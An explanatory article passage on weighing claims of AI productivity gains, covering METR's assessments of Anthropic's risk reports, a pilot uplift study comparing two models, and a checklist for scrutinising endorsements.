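Even with those limits, the assessment makes it unreasonable to dismiss a large gain reported today by citing the developers who were 19% slower in early 2025. Large gains are now plausible at a company that uses AI heavily. Some sceptics had been too cautious. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

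The assessment measures how fast a company's models improve, which depends on computing power and earlier research as well as staff productivity, so it does not confirm any individual's estimate. An engineer who says AI makes her four times as productive could be wrong even if her company is progressing twice as fast.

It also shows that a company can err on the low side. In August 2026, Anthropic said in the public version of a risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A large speed-up would have been unwelcome news in such a report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had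 already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

An earlier risk report cited a staff survey as part of the evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but gave the survey little weight because it was small, poorly framed and too coarse in its answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Whether a self-report is likely to err high or low therefore depends on its purpose.

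METR has since tried a method that needs neither self-reports nor people willing to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours to make the same program run faster and randomly assigned each of them to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on a single task, and it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. A company deciding whether to pay for an upgrade could copy the design with a task of its own.

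### Questions to put to an endorsement

- Did the person choose the task before trying the model, or pick the best result afterwards?
- What else did they try, and how often did it fail? If they don't know, treat the story as one success from an unknown number of attempts.
- Can you see the prompt, the whole answer and the exact version of the model, and has anyone else repeated the test?
- How did they know that the answer was correct? A developer can run the code, but someone who asks about an unfamiliar illness may have only the chatbot's word for it.
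- What did they compare the model with? A rival's answer to the same prompt is better evidence than a memory of last year's model.
- If they say it doubled their productivity, do they mean speed or value, and for how much of their job?
- What would they gain if you believed them, and would a higher or a lower figure suit them better?
- How old is the verdict? Praise and criticism from a year ago both describe models that few people still use.
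- Do you need the model to succeed once, with someone checking the result, or every time without supervision?
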